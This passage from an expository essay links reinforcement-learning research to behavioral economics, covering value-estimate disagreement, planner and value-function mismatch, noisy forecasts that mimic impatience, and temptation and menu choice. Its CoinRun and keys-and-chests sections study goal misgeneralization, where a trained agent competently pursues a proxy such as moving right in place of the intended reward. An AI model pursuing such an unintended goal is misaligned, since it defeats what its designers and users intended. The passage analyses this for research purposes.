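Estimates can agree and still be wrong. If the driver had missed the announcement, all three estimates would be 9, and all would be wrong. Agreement is a sign of accuracy only because of how networks learn. In familiar states, training pushes every estimate towards the rewards that actually followed. Estimates for unfamiliar states get no such correction, and they tend to drift apart because each combines the model and the value function differently.

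### What the spread is good for

To test this, Filos and colleagues trained an agent called Muesli on five Procgen games, varying the number of levels it trained on. The spread of its estimates was low on the training levels, however many there were. The spread was higher on unseen levels, but it fell as the number of training levels grew, and the agent played the unseen levels better as it fell. We would expect more experience to reduce the disagreement in this way if it came from error.

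Two details of the experiment limit what it shows. The researchers calculated the spread from k = 1 to k = 5, which leaves out the purely model-free estimate. They also added fixed random networks to the agent's value and reward predictions to make those predictions vary more in unfamiliar states, so the size of the gap between old and new levels partly reflects that choice.

An agent can use the spread to decide where to explore. The researchers showed this with a simulated two-legged robot that can earn up to 1,000 points per episode for walking. They made the task harder by setting every reward below some threshold to zero, so that a clumsy first attempt at walking earned nothing. The starting point was an agent called Dreamer, which normally acts on a learned *policy*, a rule for choosing an action in each state. These are average scores over three runs:

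| How the agent chose its actions | Rewards below 0.3 removed | Rewards below 0.5 removed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy, no planning | 570 | 80 |
| Planning without averaging | 240 | 40 |
| Planning with the average of the estimates | 690 | 210 |
| Planning with the average plus a bonus for disagreement | 1,000 | 330 |

The bonus sends the robot towards states where its estimates disagree, which are where it has the most to learn. Using five separate value functions, which takes more computation, measured uncertainty about as well, with 980 and 280. The difference between 570 and 1,000 is too large to attribute to chance, even with only three runs and standard errors of 30 to 70 points at the higher threshold.

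Averaging also helped in MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. In Space Invaders, an agent that averaged its estimates scored 97, against 54 for one using only the one-step estimate and 29 for one using only the five-step estimate. In Breakout, the corresponding scores were 22, 14 and 4. In Freeway, averaging made no real difference compared with the one-step estimate.

These gains are modest evidence that the estimates are of the same quantity. The average of several noisy measurements of a length is usually closer to the truth than a typical single measurement, but averaging two people's tastes doesn't improve accuracy because there is no correct value to approach. The 2005 rat model gives control to the more certain controller, while this agent blends all its estimates, but both methods assume a single correct answer.

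### A coin, a wall and the other side of the wall

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a Procgen game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns 10 points, the only reward in the game, and ends the level. In their training version, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. They trained the agent on 100,000 such levels, then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place.

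The trained agent generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that in new surroundings the agent remains competent but appears to pursue something other than the reward it was trained on.

Counting how often the agent gets the coin is a poor way to detect this, because many coins lie on the agent's route. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and found that the agent got the coin in 59.1% of 50,000 test levels. A crude program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.5%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at staying alive.

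The CoinRun agent has two parts, which share a network that processes the screen image. The *actor* outputs a probability for each move, and the *critic* predicts future reward. During training, the algorithm makes a move more likely if it turned out better than the critic had predicted, and less likely if it turned out worse.

Langosco and colleagues tested the critic on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. Its predictions were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage. They then made the end wall permeable. They reasoned that if the actor agreed with the critic, the agent would stay at the wall or go back to it. Instead, it went through the wall and kept moving right in all 114 cases where it got that far. In a typical run, the critic's prediction peaked just before the wall.

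### A mistake or a different goal?

Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor and the critic learned different substitutes for the coin. The actor's was moving right, and the critic's was reaching the wall. On this reading, a single reward produced two goals in one network.

A more modest explanation is that both parts were extrapolating. In training, the level ended when the agent touched the coin beside the wall, so the network never received an image from the other side. Up to that point the two parts were consistent, because moving right led to the wall and being at the wall meant the agent was about to receive 10 points. Beyond the wall, no data constrained the output of either part.

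The critic's output is also a prediction, not a preference. When the coin is somewhere else, a high value at the wall is a false prediction. The actor doesn't use the critic after training. It outputs moves directly, which makes it more like the habits without values in Miller's account. If it chose moves by comparing the critic's values, it would stop at the wall. The experiment therefore compares a prediction with a tendency, and the two can fail to match even if they don't rank outcomes differently.

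The main argument that the agent has a different goal is that it remains competent. It still avoids obstacles on the new levels, and "go right" predicts its path much better than "get the coin" does. Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal test for goal-directed behavior. It compares how probable a path would be for an agent pursuing some goal with how probable it would be for a *device*, a fixed set of reactions to what is in front of it. In a simple grid world, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path leading efficiently to the goal's former location came from a goal-directed agent, and 0.07 for a path from a policy that had memorized one route and failed elsewhere.

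However, the researchers constructed these paths by hand and did not apply the test to the CoinRun agent. The test also can't separate the two readings, because it only distinguishes competent agents from incompetent ones, and the dispute is about whether a competent agent is mistaken. Someone who walks briskly to a shop that moved last week looks as goal-directed as someone who likes standing on the corner where it used to be.

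Another of their experiments has the same ambiguity. The agent had to collect keys to open chests, and it earned reward only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect keys it could never use. It may have come to like keys. It may equally have learned a high value for picking up a key, which was correct when keys were scarce but is now out of date, like the rat's value for pressing the lever.

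### Evidence that would separate the readings

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for the coin, and placing it at random in more levels helped further. This suggests that the original agent lacked information, but retraining changes the network's weights, so it could replace a goal as easily as correct a mistake. More experience could settle whether the rat is mistaken or has a rival reward function, because a rival function would keep supplying its own reward. Nothing in the CoinRun agent supplies a separate reward for reaching the wall, and any goal the agent has is stored in the same weights as its knowledge.

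Work by Armstrong and colleagues suggests that the original training lacked only a little information about the intended goal. Their method, a proprietary algorithm from the company Aligned AI, uses unrewarded images from the new levels to produce two candidate reward functions, one for the coin and one for the right-hand end. A person then picks the correct one, which takes a single bit of information. After further training on the chosen function, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of levels. This fits the view that the original training did not settle which reward was intended, although here too the agent had to retrain before its behavior changed.

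A better test would give the agent information without changing its weights. Suppose an agent with a memory plays the same level several times and finds that the wall gives nothing while the coin gives 10 points. It should switch to the coin if it was mistaken about where the reward was, but keep going to the wall if that is its goal. The original agent can't take this test because it sees one image at a time and has no memory. An agent with a memory would also need earlier practice at learning from its attempts, since otherwise its failure to switch might only show that it hasn't learned to use its memory.

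Changing the route would help show whether the agent has a goal at all. If the only way to the end of the level begins with a long detour to the left, an agent that aims for the end should take the detour, while one that merely tends to move right should get stuck. Armstrong and colleagues show something close to the second outcome in one level, where their standard agent jumped endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it. This is only one example, but it looks more like a tendency to move right than a plan to reach the end.

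Researchers can also look for the answer in the policy itself, if it is simple enough to read. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a method for learning policies as decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions. It applies the method to a small grid where the goal is always in the same corner and the lava never moves. The resulting tree solved that grid, but its rules showed that the agent had not learned the general task of finding the goal. Reading the rules reveals this problem before the agent is tested on a new grid, but it would not by itself show whether to call the problem ignorance or a goal.

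### How rare can the informative levels be?

Since 2022, researchers have worked out more precisely when training fails to determine an agent's goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) covers the extreme case, in which two goals have the same optimal policies in every training situation. It proves that if training could return any capable agent that does well in those situations, it could return one that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere. More training of the same kind would not help, because an agent pursuing either goal would get the highest possible score.

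*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows that the problem can persist even when the training levels contain some evidence. Suppose a mouse searches mazes for cheese, each maze is worth at most 1 point, and the cheese is in the top left corner in 99% of them. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 points per maze on average. If training stops once a policy is within 0.01 of the best possible average, it may stop at this policy. The same policy may get almost nothing in a set of mazes where the cheese is always elsewhere.

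In general, goal misgeneralization is possible whenever the share of informative levels is no larger than the shortfall that training tolerates. This theorem doesn't establish how often it will happen, so the researchers ran experiments. With ordinary training on randomly sampled levels, it occurred until about 10% of the levels were informative, both in the maze with a favored corner and in a version of keys and chests. In a third task, where the cheese usually sat on a dish and the agent could learn to seek the dish, 1% informative levels were enough to prevent it. Two goals that differ only slightly in training can therefore lead to very different behavior later.

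The proposed remedy uses *regret*, the gap between the best possible score on a level and the agent's actual score. A mouse that always heads for the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and a lot when it isn't. The training program looks for high-regret levels and trains the agent on them, so rare informative levels become common in training. In theory, a policy whose worst-case regret is within some margin of the minimum will also score within that margin of the best possible on any mixture of the available levels.

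The method's success depends on how well the program can estimate regret. When the researchers gave the most flexible version the exact best score for each level, it worked well in all three tasks, even when only one level in 100,000 was informative. When it had to estimate the best score from the agent's past results, it did worse than random sampling on the keys and chests task. If an agent has never done well on a level, its past results provide little evidence of how well it could do.

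The approach also assumes that the designers can generate informative levels and that the reward is correct on them. When both assumptions hold, more training on such levels ends the disagreement, which favors the view that it was an error. But this evidence comes from retraining, so it has the same weakness as the 2% result.

The order of training may matter too. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines whether the training history of agents in a toy setting can predict what they do in unfamiliar surroundings. The agents are trained to reach one object, or first one object and then another. If their history can predict their behavior, an agent's latest reward function is not enough to determine what it will pursue.

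### Planning with a value function for another policy

Whether the two parts have different targets is debatable in CoinRun, but they do by construction in a popular design for controlling simulated robots. The agent uses a learned model to search a few steps ahead, adds a stored value for later steps, takes the first action of the best plan, and then plans again. This is the k-step formula from earlier, usually with k = 3. TD-MPC2 is a leading system of this kind.

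TD-MPC2 uses a planner to act and collect data, but its value function estimates how much reward a different policy would earn. That policy is a fast network trained alongside the planner. Training the value function on the planner's own choices would take too much computation, because it would require a search for every training example.

Ye and Elsheikh (2026), in *DPMPC*, separate the two problems that this creates:

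v(s) − V_planner(s) = [ v(s) − V_policy(s) ] + [ V_policy(s) − V_planner(s) ]

Here v is the learned value, and V_policy and V_planner are the true values of following the policy network and the planner. The first bracket is estimation error, because it compares the learned value with its own target. The second bracket is the difference between the two targets, and it is zero only when the two policies are equally good.

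Suppose the planner would earn 80 from some state, the policy network would earn 60, and the learned value is 100 (these numbers are invented). The estimation error is 100 − 60 = +40 and the difference in targets is 60 − 80 = −20, so the learned value is 20 too high for the planner. If the value function had learned its own target perfectly, it would give 60, which is 20 too low for the planner even though the estimation error is zero.

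Researchers mostly find that the learned value is too high, although the difference in targets should make it too low when the planner is the better of the two. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, compared TD-MPC2's learned values with what its policy network actually earned, which isolates the estimation error. The values were 15% too high for a simple hopping robot, 231% too high for a trotting dog, and 2,159% too high for a running humanoid with 61 controls.

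They trace this to the data. The planner avoids some actions that the policy network would take, so if the value function overrates those actions, the agent never tries them and never discovers the error. In their small example, an agent starts on the left of a network of states and correctly heads for a reward of 10, so it never visits another end state whose stored value is much too high. When it later starts on the right, that false value leads it to the wrong place. An agent that followed its stored values would have gone to the overrated state at once and corrected the error. The driver's 7.65 stayed wrong for a similar reason.

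Planning can also improve the data, so the mismatch is not purely harmful. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports that TD-MPC2 trained without its planner greatly underestimated values and predicted nearly the same value for every episode, apparently because its training data lacked the actions that lead to high rewards. The planner's random sampling helped correct this.

One remedy is to bring the two policies closer together. Lin and colleagues penalized the policy network for choosing actions that the planner would be unlikely to take. This took fewer than ten lines of code, greatly reduced the overestimation, and more than doubled the average score on a set of humanoid tasks. Ye and Elsheikh argue that the usual policy network can't fully copy the planner, because the planner may find several quite different good actions from the same state, while the network can represent only a single cluster around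 one average. They replaced the network with a diffusion model, which can represent several clusters, and got more accurate value estimates.

Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tried to reduce the overestimation directly, without bringing the two policies closer together. They added a planner to MR.Q, an agent that normally acts without one. MR.Q's model was about as accurate as TD-MPC2's, but its average score on five standard robot tasks fell from 1.46 to 0.67, on a scale where 1 is the score of an older reference method. They then trained ten value functions and always used the lowest of the ten estimates. With this and a few smaller changes, the score rose to 1.54.

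This result helps show which bracket matters more. Taking the lowest estimate reduces overestimation, and that was enough to make planning worthwhile. It doesn't make the policy network behave any more like the planner, so the targets still differ. On another set of tasks, however, the version with ten value functions scored 0.81, below MR.Q without a planner (0.84) and BMPC (0.86), which trains the policy network to imitate the planner.

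*Beyond Policy Alignment* (Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias, 2026) describes a planner that lowers its estimate of a state's value when several value functions disagree about it. The walking robot instead earned a bonus for visiting such states, but both designs treat disagreement as a sign that the agent knows little about the state. Together with two other changes, this penalty raised the average score on a difficult balancing task from 98 to 387, though scores varied very widely between runs. On a running task, the average fell from 852 to 658.

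An overrated state can look like a temptation because it draws the planner away from actions that would earn more, but the resemblance ends once the values are correct. The planner and the policy network have the same reward function and discount factor, so if both became optimal, both brackets would be zero and neither part would gain anything from removing an option. As on the cliff path, the two targets differ only because one policy is still worse than the other.

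## Patient agents who look impatient because their forecasts are noisy

Two controllers can also differ in how far ahead they look. The short-run self in Fudenberg and Levine's savings model ignores the future because it doesn't care about it, but noisy forecasts can also lead an agent to neglect the future. *Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2022) shows that an agent with noisy forecasts behaves much like an impatient one, even if it cares equally about every date.

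One example is a motorist who sees a pothole in the distance. Swerving now is worth −2 to her and hitting the pothole −4, so she ought to swerve. But most potholes are small, hitting one is worth −1 on average, and from far away she can't tell that this one is large. Motorists in her position estimate the damage at −1.3 on average, so they tend to drive on. She has misjudged the size of the later harm, but an observer might conclude that she cares less about it.

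### How caution about forecasts turns into discounting

Suppose that an agent has no time preference, so a reward of 10 next year is as good to her as a reward of 10 today. She imagines a future reward and gets a forecast:

s = u + ε

Here u is the reward's true value and ε is an error that averages zero. The error's variance N(t) grows with the delay t because distant events are harder to imagine accurately.

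She also knows what rewards of this kind are usually like. Their true values have mean μ and variance P, and both the values and the errors follow normal distributions. A very high forecast is probably due partly to a good reward and partly to a lucky error, so she should not take it at face value. Her best estimate is:

estimate = μ + D(t) · (s − μ), where D(t) = P / (P + N(t))

The weight D(t) is the share of the variation in forecasts that comes from real differences between rewards. If the forecast has no error, D(t) is 1 and she believes it completely. If the forecast is mostly noise, D(t) is close to 0 and she relies mostly on the average. Statisticians call this *shrinkage* toward her prior, meaning what she believed before the forecast.

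The errors average zero, so agents who face the same reward estimate it, on average, at μ + D(t) · (u − μ). If μ = 0, this is D(t) · u, the true value times a weight that falls with delay. That is the formula for a discounted reward, although the agents have no preference for earlier rewards. Gabaix and Laibson call this *as-if discounting*.

If the noise variance grows in proportion to the delay, N(t) = k · t, and dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by P gives:

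D(t) = 1 / (1 + ct), where c = k / P

If P = 25 and k = 5, then c = 0.2. For a reward five steps away, the noise variance is 25, the same as the variance of the rewards, and the weight is 1/2. A reward of 10 therefore looks like 5 on average. At ten steps the weight is 1/3, and at twenty it is 1/5. Economists call this pattern *hyperbolic*, because the weight falls steeply at first and then flattens out. With a constant discount factor, the weight would halve every five steps. Noise would produce that result only if its variance grew exponentially with delay, which Gabaix and Laibson consider unrealistic.

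The assumption that μ = 0 also matters. Suppose picnics are worth 4 on average and the next one will be a dull one worth 2. With c = 0.2, it appears to be worth 3 from five steps away. A discount factor below 1 can't make a pleasant event look better from a distance. Gabaix and Laibson defend μ = 0 as a natural starting point, partly because good and bad events are both common, but cases where μ is not 0 can help tell noise from impatience.

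### Reversing a choice without wanting to be bound

These agents change their minds in a predictable direction. Suppose one reward is truly worth 6 and another, which comes five steps later, is truly worth 10. With c = 0.2, the average estimates are:

| | Ten steps before the sooner reward | When the sooner reward is available |
|---|---|---|
| Sooner reward (truly 6) | 6 × 1/3 = 2 | 6 |
| Later reward (truly 10) | 10 × 1/4 = 2.5 | 10 × 1/2 = 5 |

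From a distance the later reward looks better, and close up the sooner one does. Individual forecasts vary around these averages. With P = 25, 56% of agents would pick the later reward if they had to choose ten steps ahead, and 66% would pick the sooner one once it was available. (Gabaix and Laibson write that all of them would then choose the sooner reward, but their own formula for noisy choices gives only a majority.)

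An agent with hyperbolic *preferences* would reverse in the same way. If she foresaw this, she would want to commit in advance, because her later choice would be bad by her present standards. The agent with noisy forecasts has no such reason to commit. Suppose that, ten steps ahead, she estimates the sooner reward at 2 and the later one at 2.5. Committing to the later reward is worth 2.5 to her. If she waits, she will learn the sooner reward's exact value and get a better forecast of the later one. There is a 46% chance that she will then prefer the sooner reward. Taking whichever looks better at that point is worth about 4.2 on average, so she would give up as much as 1.7 to keep her choice open.

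An observer who knows that the rewards are 6 and 10 can see that waiting will probably leave the agent worse off. The agent has only her estimates, and waiting helps on average over all the pairs of rewards that could have produced them.

The paper's main text mostly asserts that its agents have no taste for commitment, on the grounds that they have a forecasting problem and not a self-control problem. The supporting argument is in a footnote, which assumes that each new forecast contains everything useful in the earlier ones. The agent's later self therefore knows at least as much as her earlier self and has the same aims. She could always copy the choice her earlier self would have made, so she can't be expected to do worse by their shared standard.

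Later in the paper, in a version of the model with many periods, the agent acts as if she will learn nothing more. She therefore expects her later self to agree with her, so she gains nothing from either commitment or flexibility. She still wouldn't pay to bind herself, but she might accept a free commitment.

### Who knows more when the commitment is made

The footnote reveals a general condition. Between two choosers with the same ends, *binding oneself pays only if one knows something now that the later chooser will fail to use*. (This leaves aside the effort of choosing and the risk of picking an option by accident.)

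Suppose that, ten steps in advance, an expert tells the agent that the earlier reward is worth 6 and the later one 10, and that she will forget this. Her later self will have only the usual noisy forecast and will take the 6 about 66% of the time. Leaving the choice open is then worth 0.66 × 6 + 0.34 × 10, or about 7.4, while committing to the later reward is worth 10. A note to her later self would work just as well as a commitment if she trusted it. This offers a practical way to tell noisy forecasts from competing interests, since a note wouldn't help if her later self had different aims.

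The condition also explains why the homeowner in Epstein's model wanted to commit to a policy before the flood. Her later self would have more information but would misread it. So having more information later does not always make commitment pointless. The later chooser must also interpret it at least as well as the earlier one.

### Is human impatience like this?

People's choices alone can't easily show whether they are impatient or have noisy forecasts. Gabaix and Laibson prove that a researcher who fitted a standard discounting model to their agents' choices would recover D(t) and mistake it for a time preference. Their agents look the same as *naive* hyperbolic discounters, who have inconsistent preferences but don't ask for commitment either, because they don't foresee their own reversals.

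If people seem impatient because their forecasts are noisy, rather than because they prefer early rewards, their impatience should shrink as they gain experience or think for longer. Gabaix and Laibson cite an experiment by Alex Imas, Michael Kuhn and Vera Mironova in which people divided a task between the present and a later date. Those who first had an hour to think chose more patiently. In another experiment they cite, by Tommy Blanchard and Benjamin Hayden, monkeys seemed to discount rewards by 10% per second in an abstract computer task but hardly at all in a foraging task with similar timing. A fixed taste for early rewards wouldn't vary so much between tasks.

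In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2025) asked people to value both delayed payments and immediate payments that called for the same kind of discounting arithmetic. Impatience could not affect the valuations of the immediate payments, yet they showed a nearly identical hyperbolic pattern. The pattern was stronger in people who chose inconsistently or were unsure of their answers. This is good evidence that errors can produce the hyperbolic shape. It is weaker evidence for Gabaix and Laibson's particular mechanism, because people valuing immediate payments had nothing in the future to imagine, so their errors must have come from working out the values. The result also doesn't show that people have no time preference.

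People who know they are prone to such errors should welcome advice. Enke and Graeber found in *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice* that people who were nervous about making mistakes were twice as likely to follow expert advice to be more patient.

The evidence on commitment is mixed. Gabaix and Laibson point out that markets sell few products whose only purpose is commitment, and that people in experiments pay little for it. But in Casari's experiment, some of those who reversed their choices paid to commit, which neither version of this agent would do. A larger share committed when it was free, which is easier to reconcile with noisy forecasts because the agent in the many-period version would be indifferent. Noise probably explains some, but not all, human impatience, and Gabaix and Laibson treat it as one cause among several.

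### Why a shorter horizon can make a better plan

Designers of artificial agents sometimes make them short-sighted on purpose. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes two discount factors. The *evaluation discount factor*, γ_eval, is part of the task and is used to score the agent. The *guidance discount factor*, γ, is the one the agent plans with. If the agent's model of the world were exact, setting γ below γ_eval could save computation but could never improve the plan. But when the agent has learned its model from limited data, a lower γ can produce a plan that scores better under γ_eval.

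An invented example shows why a patient agent with noisy forecasts can do better by planning with a lower discount factor. Action A gives a reward of 1 now. Action B gives nothing now but has a 5% chance of a reward of 10 on the next step. With γ_eval = 0.99, B is worth about 0.5, so A is better. If the agent has tried B only twice, there is nearly a 10% chance that it won at least once and so estimates the chance of winning at 50% or more. Planning with γ = 0.99, it then values B at 4.95 or more and picks the wrong action. With γ = 0.15, one win in two tries makes B worth only 0.75, and the agent still picks A. It picks B only if it won both times, and the chance of that is 0.25%.

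The short horizon also has a drawback. If B actually succeeded half the time, the short-sighted agent would usually stick with A and lose almost 4 each time. As the agent gathers data, this drawback remains, but the short horizon's protection becomes unnecessary. After 200 tries at the original 5% success rate, the far-sighted agent would pick B well under 1% of the time.

Jiang and colleagues describe this as *overfitting*, where a learner mistakes accidents in its data for real patterns. They count the policies that would be optimal under at least one possible set of transitions between states, with the rewards held fixed. At γ = 0, barring ties, the only such policy is to take the largest immediate reward in every state. The set grows as γ rises, and in a problem with 10 states and 2 actions it eventually includes at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. The more policies the set includes,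 the more likely a bad one is to look best by luck.

Their main theorem puts a limit on how much the agent can lose by planning with γ in its estimated model. With probability at least 1 − δ:

loss ≤ R · (γ_eval − γ) / [(1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)] + [2R / (1 − γ)²] · √[ ln(2 · S · A · Π / δ) / 2n ]

R is the largest possible reward, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, Π is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ, and n is the number of times the agent has tried each action in each state.

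The first term is the loss from looking less far ahead, and it falls to zero as γ approaches γ_eval. The second is the loss from errors in the model, which grows with γ because errors add up over a longer horizon and more policies could be optimal. Only the second term contains n, so more data favours a higher γ. The bound shows the direction of the trade-off but is too loose to use for choosing γ. With γ_eval = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, the first term alone is 90R, when the highest possible value is 100R.

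Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with 10 states, 2 actions and γ_eval = 0.99. For each one, they gave the agent between 5 and 50 short sequences of random actions to learn from, then found which γ led to the best policy. The average best γ rose with the amount of data but stayed far below 0.99 even with 50 sequences. The best γ also tended to rise with more data in almost every individual problem. No single γ did well at every data size, but choosing γ by testing candidate plans on held-back data did nearly as well as the best γ.

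A shortage of computation has a similar effect. In a second experiment, the planner had an accurate model of a task in which a robot explores a map of rocks, but it could simulate only a limited number of possible futures before each move. The best planning depth was intermediate, and it increased as the number of simulations rose from 5,000 to 100,000. *HaM-World* (2026) varied only the planning horizon of an already trained agent on four control tasks. The best horizon for each task was between 6 and 14 steps. At 20 steps, the agent performed 9% to 86% worse on three of the four tasks than it did at its usual horizon.

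### Discounting as shrinkage

Later work makes the parallel with Gabaix and Laibson's agent closer. In *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020) studied temporal-difference learning, which a model-free controller uses to update its stored values. They proved that lowering the discount factor is equivalent to leaving it unchanged and penalizing the square of each value, once the rewards and the learning rate are rescaled. The penalty pulls every value toward zero, much as a prior with μ = 0 pulls down the estimate of a distant reward. In simulated robot tasks, a discount factor of about 0.99 worked best with 200,000 steps of experience, and lower ones generally worked better with less.

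*Rethinking Discount Regularization* (Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2024) proved an even closer match for model-based planning. Planning with a discount factor of 0.9 gives the same policy as planning with 0.99 in an altered model. One time in eleven, the altered model draws the next state from a fixed distribution that doesn't depend on the current state or action. In effect, the agent shrinks its predictions toward a common prior.

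It gives the prior the same share of every prediction, one in eleven, whereas Gabaix and Laibson's agent shrinks unreliable predictions more. For an action the agent has tried 10 times, the prior counts as 1 extra observation, and for an action it has tried 1,000 times, the prior counts as 100. This is the wrong way round, because the well-tested prediction needs the least correction. Rathnam and colleagues found that a prior of fixed strength worked better across their test problems.

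A lower discount factor can also act as pessimism. *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) shows that, for agents that learn from a fixed dataset and can't experiment, lowering the discount factor amounts to planning for the worst of a set of models near the estimated one. In the paper's performance guarantee, the recommended reduction shrinks toward zero as the dataset grows.

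Other precautions can also limit the harm from noisy forecasts. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports a similar trade-off for lowering the discount factor, adding random actions and simplifying policies, with a moderate amount of each giving the best results. Random actions added for this reason aren't evidence of the agent's preferences, and neither is a lower discount factor.

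Agents can't always use a short horizon as a precaution. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) points out that lowering the discount factor isn't feasible when an agent must reach a distant goal and gets little reward along the way. If the only reward is 100 steps away, a planner with γ = 0.6 gives it a weight of less than 10⁻²² and has almost nothing to guide it.

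### Telling a preference from a precaution

The simplest test is to improve the agent's knowledge and see whether its discount factor changes. A discount factor that limits error should rise as the agent gets more or better data, but there is no reason for one that expresses a preference to change. *POMRL* (2022) found that the best planning discount factor also rises when the agent puts more weight on correct prior knowledge.

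This test needs care with machines, because an agent whose designer has fixed γ at 0.6 will keep using 0.6 however much it learns. Researchers can instead check whether a higher γ would score better on the agent's own objective if the agent had more data. Nobody can look up a person's objective, so researchers have to infer it from how the person's choices change with experience. They can also look for cases like the dull picnic, where a modest reward seems better from further away.

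A demand for commitment is informative mainly when it is present. Its absence doesn't show that impatience is an error, because someone who discounts at a constant rate never reverses her choices and has no need to bind herself. A naive hyperbolic discounter may not demand commitment either, because she doesn't realise she needs it. Gabaix and Laibson argue that she should eventually learn from experience to want commitment, while an agent with noisy forecasts would only become more patient.

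A robot might plan with γ = 0.6 and also have stored values that it learned with γ = 0.99. These two controllers will often disagree, but their discount factors alone don't show whether their interests conflict. If the robot plans with 0.6 because its model is poor, a better model removes the reason for doing so, and the planner can use 0.99 too. If 0.6 is part of the planner's objective, a better model only makes the planner more effective at pursuing early rewards, and the far-sighted controller may have a lasting reason to restrict it.

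## Gym contracts and the wish to remove options one might choose by mistake

A far-sighted controller may prefer to restrict a short-sighted one, or a later chooser that has the same aims but sometimes picks the wrong option by accident. Someone who keeps two kinds of pills by the bed may lock one bottle away at night to avoid mixing them up, although neither tempts her. Economists usually treat a preference for a smaller menu as evidence of temptation, so it matters how closely a preference caused by the risk of mistakes can resemble one caused by temptation.

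### How mistakes reproduce the lunch example

Suppose option A is worth 1 and option B is worth 0, and a planner has these exact values. The controller that chooses between them has the same reward function but only a noisy estimate of each value. Each estimate is the true value plus an independent error drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The controller takes the option with the higher estimate.

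The gap between the two estimates averages 1 and has a standard deviation of √2. The controller picks B whenever that gap comes out negative:

P(B) = Φ(−1/√2) ≈ 0.24

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The menu {A, B} is therefore worth 0.76 to the planner and {A} is worth 1, so the planner would give up as much as 0.24 to have B removed.

These figures come from the lunch example, where a woman always orders the vegetarian dish and loses 0.24 by resisting the hamburger, but here no craving is involved. The planner would remove B because it has identified the better option and the controller will sometimes fail to choose it. Gabaix and Laibson's agents had no such reason to commit, because their later selves knew at least as much as they did.

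With better information, the planner no longer has a reason to remove B. If the controller averages four independent observations of each option, the standard deviation of each error halves, and the loss falls to Φ(−√2), or about 0.08. With sixteen observations it is about 0.002. The three test questions have the same answers as for the driver: the estimates share a target, data would end the disagreement, and nobody would then want B removed.

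Even a tiny difference between the options gives the planner some reason to restrict the menu. If A is better than B by d, the expected loss is d · Φ(−d/√2), which is above zero for every positive d. When d is 0.1, the controller picks B almost half the time but loses only 0.05 on average. When d is 3, the average loss is again 0.05, because the controller rarely picks B. The loss peaks at 0.24, when d is slightly above 1.

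### Two bad options instead of one

Now add a third option, C, which is also worth 0. The controller picks A only if A's estimate beats both of the others:

P(A) = ∫ φ(x − 1) · Φ(x)² dx ≈ 0.63

The term φ(x − 1) is the probability density of A's estimate at x, and Φ(x)² is the chance that the estimates for B and C both fall below x. So {A, B, C} is worth 0.63, less than {A, B} and {A, C}, which are each worth 0.76. This violates set betweenness, the condition in Gul and Pesendorfer's theory that a combined menu can't be worse than both of its parts.

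A violation of this kind can come from temptation as well as from a mistake. *Temptation-Driven Preferences* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2009) gives the example of a dieter who finds two snacks on the menu worse than one. In one version, a menu with only broccoli is worth 3 to her. Half the time she craves something sweet and half the time something salty, and she gives in only if the matching snack is on the menu. Adding either cake or chips lowers the menu's value to 1.5, and adding both lowers it to 0.

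Cravings can produce the same numbers as the noisy controller. Suppose that B alone is irresistible on 13% of days, C alone on another 13%, and both on 11%. Someone choosing from {A, B} gives in on 24% of days, and someone choosing from {A, B, C} gives in on 37%, so the menus are worth 0.76 and 0.63, as before.

Dekel and colleagues also describe a dieter who prefers a menu of broccoli and ice cream to include frozen yogurt as well, because the yogurt is a useful compromise on days when she would otherwise eat the ice cream. They value broccoli at 6, yogurt at 4 and ice cream at 0. A chooser with no cravings, whose estimates are so poor that she picks practically at random, would also want the yogurt included, because adding it raises the average value of the options from 3 to 3.33.

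To cover such cases, Dekel and colleagues replace set betweenness with two weaker conditions. First, every menu contains an item that the person would like at least as much alone as the whole menu. Second, if adding an item improves a menu, the person must sometimes choose that item, so she should strictly prefer to commit to any better item that was already there. The noisy controller satisfies both conditions on the menus above, because its average pick can't be better than the best item and it picks each item some of the time. Dekel and colleagues say of behavior that fits their theory that "it is not possible to prove that the agent was tempted."

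A theorem in *Costly Self‐Control and Random Self‐Indulgence* (Dekel and Lipman, 2012) makes the difficulty more general by showing that the match between costly resistance and occasional surrender in the lunch example also holds when the temptations are uncertain. The noisy controller resembles someone who occasionally gives in, because its estimates on a given day amount to a random ranking of the options. The mathematics of menus is the same whether that ranking is a craving or a bad estimate.

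### Contracts to exercise more, and to exercise less

People can also make mistakes when they choose the menu. The planner in the A and B example correctly predicted someone else's errors, but a person who signs up for a restriction may have misjudged its value.

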